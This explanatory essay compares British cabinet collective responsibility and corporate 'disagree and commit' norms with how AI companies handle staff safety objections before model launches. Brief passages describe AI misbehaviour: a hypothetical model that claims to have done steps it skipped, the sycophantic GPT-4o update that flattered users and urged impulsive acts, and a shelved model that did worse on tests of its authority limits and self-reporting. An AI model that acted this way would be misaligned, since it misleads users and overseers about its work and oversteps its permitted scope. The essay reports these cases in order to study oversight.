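# Collective responsibility and safety dissent inside AI companies

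## What it means to own a decision together

Collective responsibility is the British convention that ministers argue in private, then all publicly support the decision or resign. *Collective responsibility*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, dates the convention to the eighteenth century. Many other organisations expect something similar. Company boards want directors to support a strategy once they have voted on it, and hospitals want surgeons to follow the protocol a committee chose. People tend to work harder on a decision they regard as theirs, and outsiders can deal with one position instead of several. But the expectation can also hide a warning, because a member who saw a danger and lost the argument has to support the decision in public.

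This problem is acute at AI companies. Their own staff test new models before release, and a safety objection may be the only early sign of trouble. A safety objection here means a stated judgement by someone inside the organisation that a decision creates or ignores a serious risk.

Suppose a safety researcher has spent two weeks testing a model that her company wants to release on Thursday. On long tasks, the model sometimes skips a step but reports having done it. At Tuesday's launch meeting, she argues for a month's delay. The head of product replies that the model beats its predecessor on almost every other test. The executive in charge hears them both and approves the launch. On Wednesday morning, she finds four requests in her inbox. The deployment team needs her monitoring scripts by noon. A colleague who missed the meeting wants to know who argued for what. The communications office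 has drafted a post in which she calls the model the company's safest yet. The safety report, due out with the model, lists her as an author.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company had prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions. But some of the model designers who tested it by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company weighed these impressions against the numbers and launched. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged on impulsive acts, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy. Staff finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on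 the Sunday night and began restoring the old version on the Monday. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". Unlike the researcher in the invented case, who knows exactly what she fears, no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style.

### Four duties

The four requests she received involve four different duties, which people often blur when they talk about "owning" a decision. Handing over the scripts means helping to carry out the decision. The colleague's question tests whether she keeps the discussion confidential. The post would require her public support, and being listed as an author would mean accepting a share of the blame if the model misbehaves.

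British ministers have all four obligations. Under the *Ministerial Code*, the prime minister's rulebook for ministers, they may "argue freely in private" but must keep "a united front" once they have reached a decision. They must ensure that departments implement what cabinet agreed, and they may not disclose one another's views, the advice of officials, or which committee took the decision. They also share the blame. Under the *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the official guide to the workings of British government, ministers "carry joint responsibility for all the Government's policies and decisions", even if they missed the meeting or disliked the outcome. Ministers who cannot accept this may resign.

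In courts that allow dissents, by contrast, a judge who disagrees with the outcome can publish a dissenting opinion explaining why, and the court prints it beside the judgment. The order still binds the parties as a unanimous one would, and the judge normally keeps quiet about what colleagues said in deliberation. But the judge does not publicly support the outcome, and nobody who reads the judgment can fairly blame the dissenter for it.

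In the British civil service, the top official in each department is also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee for how the department spends its money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that the accounting officer considers improper or poor value, the official can object and ask for a written instruction, which they must then obey. Unlike cabinet members, who share the blame for the decisions they carry out, the accounting officer implements the decision "but the minister bears responsibility for it", according to the Institute for Government.

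Each duty serves a different purpose. An organisation cannot act unless people carry out its decisions. Confidentiality helps people speak candidly, and the Institute for Government warns that frequent leaks make ministers less willing to contribute honestly. Public support denies the opposition an easy line of attack. People who will share the blame for a decision have a reason to argue hard before it is made. Only carrying out the decision is strictly necessary to release a model on schedule. Confidentiality and public support are the duties that hide objections.

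It does not follow that an organisation can keep the duty to carry out decisions and drop the others. A defender of the British rule would reply that the duties support one another, because ministers would put less effort into a policy they could later disown, and people speak less freely when they expect their arguments to appear in the newspaper. The judge is also an imperfect counterexample, since a court, unlike a government, does not have to win a parliamentary vote on its decisions. How much an AI company would lose by loosening these duties is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from duty to duty.

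### Disagree and commit

The best-known norm of this kind in technology companies is "disagree and commit", which means that people argue before a decision, then carry it out fully whatever their view was. Its origin is uncertain. Tunguz's *Disagree and commit* traces the idea to *High Output Management*, by Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel. Grove was famous there for a blunt style of debate that he called "constructive confrontation", and Bentley's *How Intel’s ‘Constructive Confrontation’ Can Still Work in the 21st Century Workplace* (2017) credits him more than anyone for Silicon Valley's confrontational manners. Others attribute the phrase itself to Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems, who was telling people some time between 1983 and 1991 to agree and commit, disagree and commit, or get out of the way. Amazon made "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit" one of its leadership principles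 in 2010 or 2011. The principle obliges leaders to challenge decisions they think are wrong, "even when doing so is uncomfortable or exhausting".

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made the case for the norm in a letter to shareholders, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*. Much of his case concerns speed. He thought that managers should make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like, because waiting for 90% usually means being slow. Nobody can know at that point who is right, so he thought a manager who is convinced but lacks consensus should ask the others to gamble on the idea. In the letter's example, Bezos deferred to a team at Amazon's film studio that wanted to make a new series. He told the team that he doubted the series would be interesting enough, thought it complicated to produce and disliked the business terms. But he wrote back at once to "disagree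 and commit", so the team did not have to spend weeks winning him over.

The norm also makes it clearer who is accountable. If everyone must agree before anything happens, the whole group is responsible for a failure, even if half of them never believed in the decision. Under disagree and commit, one person decides and the others know who. The norm also keeps people from reopening settled questions. Bezos observed that when nobody has the authority to end an argument, the side with more stamina wins, and he called "You've worn me down" an awful way to make decisions.

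Bezos limited the advice, though. He said that light procedures suit reversible decisions, and that teams whose objectives fundamentally differ should take the dispute to senior people early. A safety team and a product team may well fit that description. A launch is also only partly reversible. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, but by then people had already taken its advice, and a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them at all. Unlike the studio team, which was risking Amazon's money, a company that releases a dangerous model risks the safety of people who never agreed to the risk.

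Strictly read, disagree and commit demands wholehearted execution and does not address the other duties. Bezos told every shareholder about his doubts about the series. An employee with less power may hear the same words as an instruction to sound enthusiastic, and Tunguz's version, in which everyone commits to the decision's "success", leans toward that reading. The norm also doesn't make anyone responsible for recording objections or revisiting them when results come in, so a company can follow it faithfully and still lose track of who had warned of what.

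### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard account of the choices open to an employee who cannot commit to a decision is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). It asks what people do when a firm or other organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and press for change from within (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but where leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

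Staying can also make dissent ineffective. Hirschman discussed the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to expect their doubts, gave them a regular place in the discussion and then discounted them. The dissenters could feel they had done their duty and their colleagues could feel they had listened, but policy went on as before.

Collective responsibility sharpens the choice because a minister can dissent in private but must resign to dissent in public. American cabinet members aren't bound by this convention but can face much the same choice. Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, opens with James Mattis, who disagreed deeply and fairly openly with Donald Trump's foreign policy for two years as his defence secretary before resigning.

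Resigning can be a way to express dissent. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced a resignation on the social network X, citing fear of human extinction from AI. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, though the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown that same week. Few memos get that much attention, but an employee can resign from a company only once, and afterwards no longer sees test results or attends launch meetings. Someone who leaves stops carrying out and defending the company's decisions, but usually still has a duty of confidentiality. Similarly, a British minister who resigns must hand back any cabinet papers.

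### When an objection is visible

Much useful dissent falls between silence and resignation, and what matters there is whether it leaves a record. A *visible objection* is one that somebody has recorded, that reaches someone other than the person who overruled it, that gets an answer, and that people can find later.

Recording an objection forces the objector to be exact. A manager can check "the model reports steps that it skipped" but not "it feels slightly off." A second reader matters because the person who overruled an objection has the most to gain from forgetting it. Without a required answer, objectors can end up like Hirschman's Vietnam officials, whom everybody heard and nobody had to rebut. If people can find the objection later, they can go back after an accident or a successful launch and see whose judgement deserved more weight. The company doesn't have to accept the objection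 or publish it, since the second reader might be a board member or an auditor.

The accounting officer's procedure nearly meets the full standard. The official puts the objection and the reasons for it in writing. If the minister insists, the minister has to give a written instruction, and the papers go to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's accounts for Parliament. Since 2011 there has been a presumption in favour of publishing these instructions, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Directions*, and anyone can now look up the ones on the withdrawal of Pacer trains or on shares for Royal Mail employees. The procedure is weakest on the reply, because the minister doesn't have to answer the objection. It also protects an official at the very top of a department, and on questions of money. A researcher several levels down has more to fear from retaliation,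 meaning any penalty for raising a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings.

Cabinet does worse by these tests. A minister's objection is heard by every colleague at the table and may enter the minutes, but no outsider is supposed to learn of it. The GPT-4o testers did worse still. The people who decided heard their unease and launched anyway, and the public knows this only because OpenAI chose to publish an account a week later. In it, the company committed to blocking future launches on qualitative signals even when the numbers look good. That would give testers' doubts more weight, but it doesn't create a record of doubts that fail to persuade the people deciding.

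### Who decides on a launch, and who knows the risks

The company that built a model ordinarily decides whether to release it. OpenAI's 2025 description of its procedure is a fair example. Staff run automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experts try out the model. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mainly test what a malicious user could do with it, and outside testers also take part for the most advanced models. The last step is an A/B test with a small number of users. After these steps, OpenAI wrote, "we decided to launch the model", but it did not say which person or committee decided or how opinions divided.

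The same kind of process can end in a refusal. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one concerning the limits of its authority and the other its reports of its own actions. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and announced the result, and outsiders could not independently tell whether an earlier model had barely met the same standard after an argument.

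Outsiders therefore depend on what companies publish and on what insiders are willing to tell them, and the two can differ. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and not taking the care that the technology needed. OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Readers of the twelve reports could learn what the tests had found, but they did not learn Robinson's view of the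 company's habits until he resigned.

Companies also have a say in which research is published. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. He is one critic who had left the company, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If his account is accurate, people who saw the research before it was filtered knew more about the risks than anyone who relied on the published version.

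## Cabinet collective responsibility in Britain: the rule and its record

No statute created the rule that British ministers keep their disagreements private. *The collective responsibility of Ministers* (Gay and Powell, 2004), a House of Commons Library paper, describes it as a tactic that ministers first used against the king. The Hanoverian kings usually saw their ministers one at a time, in a room called the closet, and expected most of them to discuss only their own departments. So ministers agreed in the anteroom what to say, then went in separately and told the king the same thing. In 1746 they resigned together. These tactics left the king much less choice, because he heard the same advice from every minister and might lose them all by dismissing one.

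As governments came to depend on votes in the House of Commons, ministers began using the tactic on Parliament. In 1841 Lord Melbourne, the prime minister, reminded his cabinet that it had not settled what to say about the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. Ministers could say they wanted corn to be dearer, cheaper or steady in price. "I don't care which," he told them, "but we had better all tell the same story." Melbourne wanted ministers to present a united position, but he did not ask them to believe it or answer for it.

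In April 1878, Lord Salisbury set out a stricter version of the rule, which covered blame as well as speech. He had just replaced Lord Derby, who had resigned as foreign secretary over the government's preparations for a possible war with Russia. Salisbury told the House of Lords that a cabinet member who does not resign is "absolutely and irretrievably responsible" for everything the cabinet decides, and may not claim afterwards that he accepted one decision as a compromise or that his colleagues talked him into another. He thought that ministers could not be jointly responsible to Parliament on any other terms. Constitutional lawyers still quote his version.

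The UK government's current *Ministerial Code* still allows ministers to argue in private but requires them to be united in public. The version in force when officials wrote the *Cabinet Manual* in 2011 applied the principle "save where it is explicitly set aside". The present code omits those words from its statement of the principle, though prime ministers still use the power to set the principle aside. In *Assisted Dying*, a letter to all ministers, Burnham (2026) let them vote as they wished on one bill and said the rule would apply as usual to all other business.

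### How a decision gets agreed

A health secretary who wants to ban the sale of energy drinks to children first has to find out whether she can decide this alone. Under the *Cabinet Manual*, a proposal needs collective agreement if it affects more than one department, is likely to attract significant public criticism, or has caused a dispute that departments cannot settle between themselves. Officials in the Cabinet Secretariat, who serve the cabinet as a whole, advise on doubtful cases, and the prime minister makes the final decision. A few large decisions do not go through this process. For example, the chancellor shows the Budget to the cabinet on the morning of the speech and expects colleagues to accept it.

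The energy drinks ban affects shops and schools, so the health secretary must consult the departments responsible for them, and the Treasury too if the ban costs money. Treasury ministers have an unusual power, because the committee will not agree to a proposal with spending implications unless they are content. If her department and the Treasury cannot agree, her paper must record the Treasury's position in words the Treasury accepts. No other department has quite this protection, so ministers elsewhere who object to the ban have to rely on her to describe their views fairly, or write in themselves.

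She then writes to the chair of the relevant cabinet committee with the proposal and a deadline for replies, normally at least six working days away. Ministers call this a write-round and make most collective decisions this way, without a meeting. Colleagues reply to the chair and copy in the prime minister and every committee member. The chair then writes back to tell her whether the proposal is agreed and on what conditions. If the letters do not settle the matter, the chair can call a meeting.

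Papers for a committee meeting should go out at least 48 hours in advance and cover a policy's risks and disadvantages as well as its benefits. The secretariat can refuse a poor paper or write its own note, and any member can submit a rival paper. The chair sums up the committee's decision. Officials circulate minutes within 24 hours, and ministers have another 24 to correct errors of fact.

To protect collective responsibility, the minutes record the main points without attributing most ministers' contributions. They generally name only the chair and the minister who introduced the item. A historian reading the file decades later may therefore learn that someone warned of a black market in energy drinks, but not who. The procedure does well at making objections visible to the committee, since a written objection reaches every member, but badly at letting anyone trace a warning to the person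 who gave it.

After that the decision binds every minister, including those whose departments had no part in it. Better Government Initiative's *Cabinet Government* (2013) notes that the health secretary need not return to her colleagues over details of implementation, as long as they fit the agreed principles. This gives her a good deal of latitude that her colleagues do not have.

### What the rule demands of a minister

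Voting is the clearest test of collective responsibility. A minister who votes against the government without permission should expect to lose office at once. Gay and Powell say that an unauthorised abstention should generally have the same result, because the convention requires ministers to support the government, not merely avoid dissent. Speech is harder to police. Ministers in Margaret Thatcher's cabinets used code words to signal disagreement over economic policy while professing loyalty. Nigel Lawson, the chancellor, refused to put his name to the 1988 bill that introduced the poll tax, a flat local charge on each adult. He could not bring himself to speak for it, but he did not speak against it in public either. He kept his job, and voters learned the extent of his opposition from his memoirs, after the tax had failed.

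Gladstone and Harold Wilson, prime ministers about a century apart, disagreed over whether ministers must answer for decisions they never discussed. Gladstone held that cabinet ministers had a duty to support a decision only if they had taken part in the discussion. Wilson replied that nobody would accept this today, since government had grown too large for every minister to discuss everything. Wilson's view is now the official one. It is easier to administer, but it removes a protection for individual ministers, because the prime minister no longer has to consult them before expecting their support.

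### The Crossman diaries

Richard Crossman, a Labour minister from 1964 to 1970, kept a detailed diary of cabinet meetings and meant to publish it, but he died in 1974. The cabinet secretary, Sir John Hunt, objected to the first volume because it attributed opinions to individual ministers and advice to individual officials. The *Sunday Times* began printing extracts anyway, and the attorney general went to court to stop both the newspaper and the book's publishers.

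The court had to decide whether a constitutional convention could support a legal ban. In his October 1975 judgment in *Attorney General v Jonathan Cape*, Lord Widgery, the lord chief justice, accepted that ministers' opinions in cabinet are confidential and that a court can stop their publication when the public interest clearly requires it. He based this on the ordinary law of confidence, which protects secrets that one person entrusts to another, rather than on the convention itself. The government had to show that disclosure would do harm now. Since the events were about ten years old, Widgery did not believe that the book would inhibit free discussion in the cabinet of 1975, even though some of the same people sat in it and the country's problems had "a distressing similarity" to those of a decade before. He refused the injunction.

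Widgery treated the need for secrecy as fading with time. Ministers need to know that a colleague will not quote them next week, but he saw no evidence that they would speak less freely for fear of a book ten years later. In 1976 a committee under Lord Radcliffe proposed that former ministers should wait fifteen years before revealing confidential exchanges with colleagues and officials. The *Ministerial Code* still refers to the Radcliffe rules and forbids serving ministers to publish a book about their ministerial experience. Neither rule does much to stop a determined author. Robin Cook, for example, left the cabinet in March 2003 and published his account of its discussions of Iraq that autumn.

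### Resignation as the price of dissent

Michael Heseltine, Thatcher's defence secretary, walked out of a cabinet meeting on 9 January 1986 and resigned in a dispute over Westland, a struggling British helicopter manufacturer. Heseltine wanted a group of European companies to rescue it, while Thatcher and Leon Brittan, the trade and industry secretary, leaned towards the American company Sikorsky. Officially the government was neutral and left the choice to Westland's shareholders, but Heseltine campaigned for the European bid. People around Brittan leaked part of a letter from a government law officer that damaged Heseltine's case. Thatcher then told the cabinet that ministers must clear any statement about Westland with officials, even one that repeated what they had already said, and Heseltine refused.

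Thatcher considered this a plain breach of collective responsibility. Heseltine complained that she had broken it first by cancelling a ministerial meeting at which he had expected to argue for the European bid. She denied having promised the meeting. Their quarrel resembled the one between Gladstone and Wilson, since Heseltine thought he owed his colleagues silence only if they had heard him out. The shareholders chose Sikorsky the following month. Brittan resigned over the leak, and Heseltine stayed out of government for nearly five years.

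Cook resigned as leader of the House of Commons on 17 March 2003, the day before MPs voted on the invasion of Iraq. He told them he could not accept collective responsibility for a war without international agreement or domestic support. He also said Iraq "probably has no weapons of mass destruction in the commonly understood sense", meaning a working device that it could deliver against a city. The government's public case rested on the opposite claim. MPs applauded him, which is rare in the Commons, but approved the war the next day by 412 votes to 149. Investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons after the invasion, but Cook never held office again.

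Cook's resignation made his objection highly visible and put his reasons on the parliamentary record under his own name. But by the time he could speak publicly, the troops were already in place, and MPs had one day to weigh what he said. He had been voicing doubts in cabinet for months, and the public could not know how serious they were. Someone who is allowed to object publicly only by resigning has a reason to wait until everything else has failed. Resignations can also damage a leader more than a policy. Sir Geoffrey Howe resigned in November 1990 over Europe and Thatcher's way of running her cabinet, and his departure helped end her premiership within the month.

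### Iraq: a decision that cabinet did not test

Cook's cabinet colleagues stayed, so by Salisbury's standard they were all responsible for the war. Two official inquiries later looked at how thoroughly they had examined the decision to invade.

Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found that Iraq was a specific item at 24 cabinet meetings in the year before the invasion. At these meetings, Tony Blair and two or three senior ministers briefed the others orally, without papers. Officials had written excellent papers, but neither the cabinet nor any of its committees discussed them. The ministers, officials and military officers most closely involved did the main work in some 25 smaller meetings. Butler concluded that ministers outside that group would have found it much harder to apply their own judgement. The informality reduced the "scope for informed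 collective political judgement", a phrase Gay and Powell quote.

Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, had far more documents and reached a harsher verdict. In July 2002 Blair had sent President George W. Bush a note that began by promising to be with him, "whatever", and had not discussed it with his cabinet colleagues. The inquiry listed later decisions that a cabinet committee or a small group of ministers should have considered on the basis of agreed written advice, but did not.

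Their clearest example was the legal advice. On 7 March 2003 Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, advised Blair in a long written opinion that a further United Nations resolution would be the safest legal course. He thought a reasonable case existed for going to war without one, but was not confident that a court would agree. Ten days later the cabinet received a short statement, written as an answer to a parliamentary question, that war would be lawful. It left out the arguments on the other side. The inquiry found that ministers had little appetite for questioning Goldsmith about it, and that they should have known of the legal uncertainties. Under the *Ministerial Code*, ministers who summarise a law officer's advice in cabinet papers should attach the full text, and the code of the time contained a similar provision.

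Both defenders and critics of collective responsibility can cite this case. Defenders can say that Blair abandoned proper cabinet government and that the remedy is to follow the procedure. The *Cabinet Manual*, written after Butler's report, accordingly calls for papers that set out risks, in time for ministers to read them. But it also lets the prime minister decide how cabinet works, and it sets no quorum. Critics can reply that ministers were fully bound to defend the decision even though the process meant to justify that duty had hardly taken place. Ministers who had seen neither the officials' papers nor Goldsmith's doubts argued publicly for the war, and under Wilson's version of the rule they had no ground for complaint.

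Better papers might have changed nothing. Most of the cabinet trusted Blair and believed the intelligence, and Cook had developed his doubts with much the same access as they had. The inquiries showed that cabinet did not test the decision, but could not show that the decision would have failed such a test.

### When ministers stopped obeying, 2018 to 2019

Blair had a large majority and could have enforced the rule whenever he liked, but he did not always do so. He kept Clare Short, the international development secretary, in the cabinet after she called his approach to Iraq "reckless" on BBC radio nine days before the war vote. Theresa May, who lost her majority in the 2017 election, was far less free to enforce the rule.

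Theresa May's cabinet was divided over how closely Britain should stay tied to the European Union after leaving it. Boris Johnson, her foreign secretary, set out his own positions in articles and interviews between 2016 and 2018, and the Institute for Government notes that she decided not to discipline him. In July 2018 the cabinet agreed to a plan at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. May then wrote to Conservative MPs that she had let colleagues express individual views while the policy was developing, and that "collective responsibility is now fully restored". David Davis, the minister in charge of Brexit, resigned two days after the meeting, and Johnson resigned the next day. Two more cabinet ministers resigned in November over the draft withdrawal treaty.

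Until March 2019 the convention was working in its way, since ministers who could not defend the policy were resigning. On 13 March the government told its MPs to vote against a motion rejecting any departure from the EU without a deal, after backbenchers had amended the motion to make it stronger. Four cabinet ministers, Amber Rudd, David Gauke, Greg Clark and David Mundell, abstained and kept their posts. Sarah Newton, a junior minister, voted for the motion and resigned, as the convention required all five to do.

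The following day, eight ministers who sat in cabinet voted against a government motion to ask the EU for more time. The Institute for Government gives this as its example of ministers openly opposing the government without punishment. It is a weaker example than the abstentions, because May had allowed a free vote and the eight broke no party instruction. But they still opposed her government's motion on the central question of her premiership. Stephen Barclay, the Brexit secretary, closed the debate by commending the motion and then voted against it. Andrea Leadsom, who managed the government's business in the Commons as leader of the House, was also among the eight, and stayed in her post until late May. Julian Smith, the chief whip, whose job was to get the party's MPs to vote with the government, told the BBC that it was the worst cabinet indiscipline in British political history.

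May could still punish a minister. On 1 May 2019 she dismissed Gavin Williamson, the defence secretary, because she believed he had leaked a discussion in the National Security Council. Williamson denied it and refused to resign. Seven weeks earlier she had tolerated abstentions by four ministers, partly because losing all four at once might have brought the government down. Only the prime minister can enforce the rule, and doing so becomes harder as the cabinet becomes more divided.

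### The defence and the criticism

Lord Palmerston, as prime minister, defended the rule to Gladstone, his chancellor, by arguing that whatever a minister says in public "must to a certain degree commit his colleagues". They must either appear to agree or contradict him and reveal the split. He also argued that Gladstone had given up the independence of an ordinary MP by accepting office. Palmerston's reasoning still holds in a government of more than a hundred ministers, few of whom could speak with authority on one another's policies.

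Salisbury defended collective responsibility on grounds of accountability. If ministers could disown decisions they had privately opposed, MPs could not hold any of them fully responsible for what the government did. The rule gives Parliament a single body that it can keep or remove. It also stops ambitious ministers from taking credit for popular decisions while leaving their colleagues to take the blame for unpopular ones.

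It is plausible that confidentiality lets ministers argue honestly, and Widgery accepted that premature disclosure could do harm. But this defence is the hardest of the three to check, because the conversations are secret. Confidentiality alone also does not make ministers argue. In early 2003 they had as much privacy as the convention could give them, and they hardly questioned the attorney general.

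In 1963, in an introduction to Walter Bagehot's Victorian classic *The English Constitution*, Crossman argued that power had passed from the cabinet to the prime minister. He said collective responsibility now meant "collective obedience", with ministers bearing the blame for decisions they no longer took together. His later diaries complicate this claim, since they often show ministers arguing, and sometimes winning. Dominic Cummings, who later became Johnson's chief adviser in Downing Street, criticised write-rounds on similar grounds in 2015. According to PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays*, he called them a "Potemkin system" that gives ministers no real power to oppose anything.

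Another complaint is that the convention makes ministers pretend to agree. Geoffrey Marshall, a constitutional scholar, divided it into three principles: a government needs the confidence of the Commons, its members speak and vote together, and their discussions stay private. Gay and Powell, drawing on this division, call unanimity "a constitutional fiction, but one which must be maintained". Journalists and MPs know it is a fiction. Ministers have no legitimate way to register dissent short of resigning, so the unhappy ones brief newspapers anonymously, as both sides did over Westland. An anonymous briefing is a poor substitute for a recorded objection, because nobody has to stand by it or give reasons, and it may be an attack on a rival. If leaks then make colleagues more guarded, the rule has damaged the candour it exists to protect. Defenders argue instead that weak enforcement causes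 the leaks. May's government had weak enforcement and constant leaks, but its record does not show which came first.

The historical record has the same limitation. Every modern British government has worked under collective responsibility, so there is no way to know what would have happened in 2003 if ministers could have published their doubts and stayed in cabinet. Northern Ireland's executive has no such rule, as the Institute for Government explains, but its system requires unionist and nationalist parties to govern together, which could explain any difference in its record. The cases are also a skewed sample, because inquiries follow disasters and resignations make the news, while confidentiality hides the times when a minister objects in a write-round and the policy improves. The cases show particular ways in which the rule can fail, such as binding ministers to a decision they had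 not been equipped to judge, but they don't show how often it fails or whether a looser rule would fail less.

### The plans of 2026

In a March 2026 press release, *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, the Cabinet Office promised to reform collective agreement so that decisions would come faster. Officials had told PoliticsHome that departments usually settle their disagreements before a write-round begins, so the formal stage can add weeks without changing anything. Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, called the process the "bane of every minister's life", but warned that without it ministers would be "blindsided" on matters within their own brief.

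The government has been slow to give details. On 22 April Nick Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that collective agreement was part of a wider programme to cut bureaucracy. When an MP asked which decisions since July 2024 the reform would have speeded up, he answered on 9 June that the options were still being analysed.

Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Re:State, suggested to PoliticsHome that ministers should have a fixed time to reply to a write-round, and that missing the deadline should count as consent. This would stop a department from blocking a policy by ignoring it. But a minister whose officials were slow to spot a problem would also take on full responsibility for the policy by saying nothing. Pickles cautioned that reform must not weaken the government's ability to see how a decision in one department affects others. A short deadline is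 safest where a proposal is easy to reverse, and riskiest where its dangers lie outside the expertise of the department proposing it.

Keir Starmer also announced on 2 June that officials would update the *Cabinet Manual* for the first time since 2011 (Starmer, 2026). The cabinet secretary, Dame Antonia Romeo, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the government hoped to publish the new edition in early 2027 (reproduced in Beyond the Vote, 2026). Ministers say the manual only describes existing rules and conventions (UK Parliament, 2026), so any change to collective agreement would have to be made before the manual could include it.

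Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister by the end of August. In September his government sent ministers a letter on speeding up their work, HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026). It starts with consultations, legal risk and judicial review, and leaves collective agreement for later, if at all. Under the letter, ministers may act on any tenable legal argument, even where the risk of losing in court is high. Colleagues who must share responsibility for such a decision will need to see the lawyers' doubts as well as their conclusion. The cabinet did not see those doubts in March 2003.

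## When British governments formally suspended the rule

When a cabinet cannot agree, a prime minister can use two devices that let ministers disagree openly and keep their jobs. In a free vote, a party or government gives its members no instruction on how to vote in Parliament. In an agreement to differ, the government announces that it is suspending collective responsibility on one named issue. Gay and Powell distinguish the two by whether the government has a policy. It usually has none on free-vote questions such as abortion and capital punishment, so ministers can vote either way without dissenting. In an agreement to differ, the government has a policy and lets some ministers openly oppose it.

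In practice governments have blurred this distinction, and the freedom they gave ministers has varied a good deal from case to case.

### Tariffs, 1932

Ramsay MacDonald led a National Government, a coalition of Conservatives, Liberals and a few Labour ministers formed in the financial crisis of 1931. Its parties fought that year's election as allies but disagreed about tariffs. In January 1932 most of the cabinet agreed to a general tariff on imports, and four free traders proposed to resign: Sir Herbert Samuel, the home secretary, Sir Archibald Sinclair, the Scottish secretary, Sir Donald Maclean, the education minister, and Lord Snowden, a former Labour chancellor. MacDonald persuaded them to stay by offering to let them disagree in public. They asked for freedom to speak and vote against any tariff proposal, the same freedom for MPs, and no pressure from the whips.

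*The Times* printed the terms on 23 January. Ministers who could not support the majority on "import duties and cognate matters" were "at liberty to express their views by speech and vote". The cabinet said it was united on everything else and set no end date. The dissenters could attack the tariff even from the government's own bench in the Commons. The government still whipped the vote, according to the constitutional lawyer Sir Ivor Jennings, so the dissenters did not get everything they had asked for.

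The Labour opposition proposed a motion of no confidence. Its leader, George Lansbury, said that there could be no such thing as a collective conscience and asked the dissenters whether they would still vote against the government if their votes would bring it down. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, replied for the government that "we have collective responsibility for the departure from collective action". Part of his argument was that no party's fate depended on the experiment, because the government had a majority of 493. He said that the same thing in a one-party government would have been "absolutely dangerous". MPs rejected the motion by 438 votes to 39.

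The agreement lasted just over eight months. Maclean died in June, and on 28 September the other three dissenters resigned over the Ottawa agreements, which gave trade within the British Empire preferential tariffs. The January terms seem broad enough to have let them stay and oppose Ottawa in public. Jennings mocked them for swallowing the camel of a general tariff and then straining at the gnat of imperial preference. A kinder explanation is that the freedom to object had changed nothing, and each new measure made it harder to remain in a government committed to protection. MacDonald stayed on as prime minister for nearly three more years.

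Jennings thought the arrangement was a mistake. He argued that a cabinet that agrees on fundamentals can compromise on the rest, and that one that doesn't should make way for a new grouping of parties. He conceded that it had done no harm, provided nobody treated it as a precedent.

### Europe, 1975 and 1977

Harold Wilson did treat it as a precedent, and he did so in a one-party government, the case Baldwin had warned about. Labour had taken office in 1974 promising to renegotiate Britain's membership of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, and to let voters decide on the result. In late November three cabinet ministers, Michael Foot, Tony Benn and Peter Shore, wrote to Wilson that their convictions were too deep for the normal cabinet process to set aside. They suggested a temporary agreement to differ on that single issue, and Wilson announced one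 on 23 January 1975. Once the government had made its recommendation, ministers who disagreed could campaign against it in the referendum.

The government recommended staying in, and on 7 April Wilson issued detailed guidelines. Dissenting ministers could argue for withdrawal "in the country", but not in Parliament or on official business. A dissenter who had to speak for the government on Europe was to state its position and not be drawn into criticising it, and other ministers would take over parliamentary questions where necessary. Every British minister would keep to government policy at meetings in Brussels. Wilson also asked ministers on opposite sides not to confront each other on the same platform or programme.

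Eric Heffer, a junior industry minister, broke the guidelines two days later, when the Commons was debating the government's decision to stay in the EEC. The vote was free, so he could have voted against the decision and kept his post. Instead he made a speech against it, saying he spoke as the member for Liverpool Walton. Wilson dismissed him at once and wrote that Heffer had known of the cabinet's ruling. Heffer said he had expected to be dismissed and had wanted to show his opposition to "a licensed freedom".

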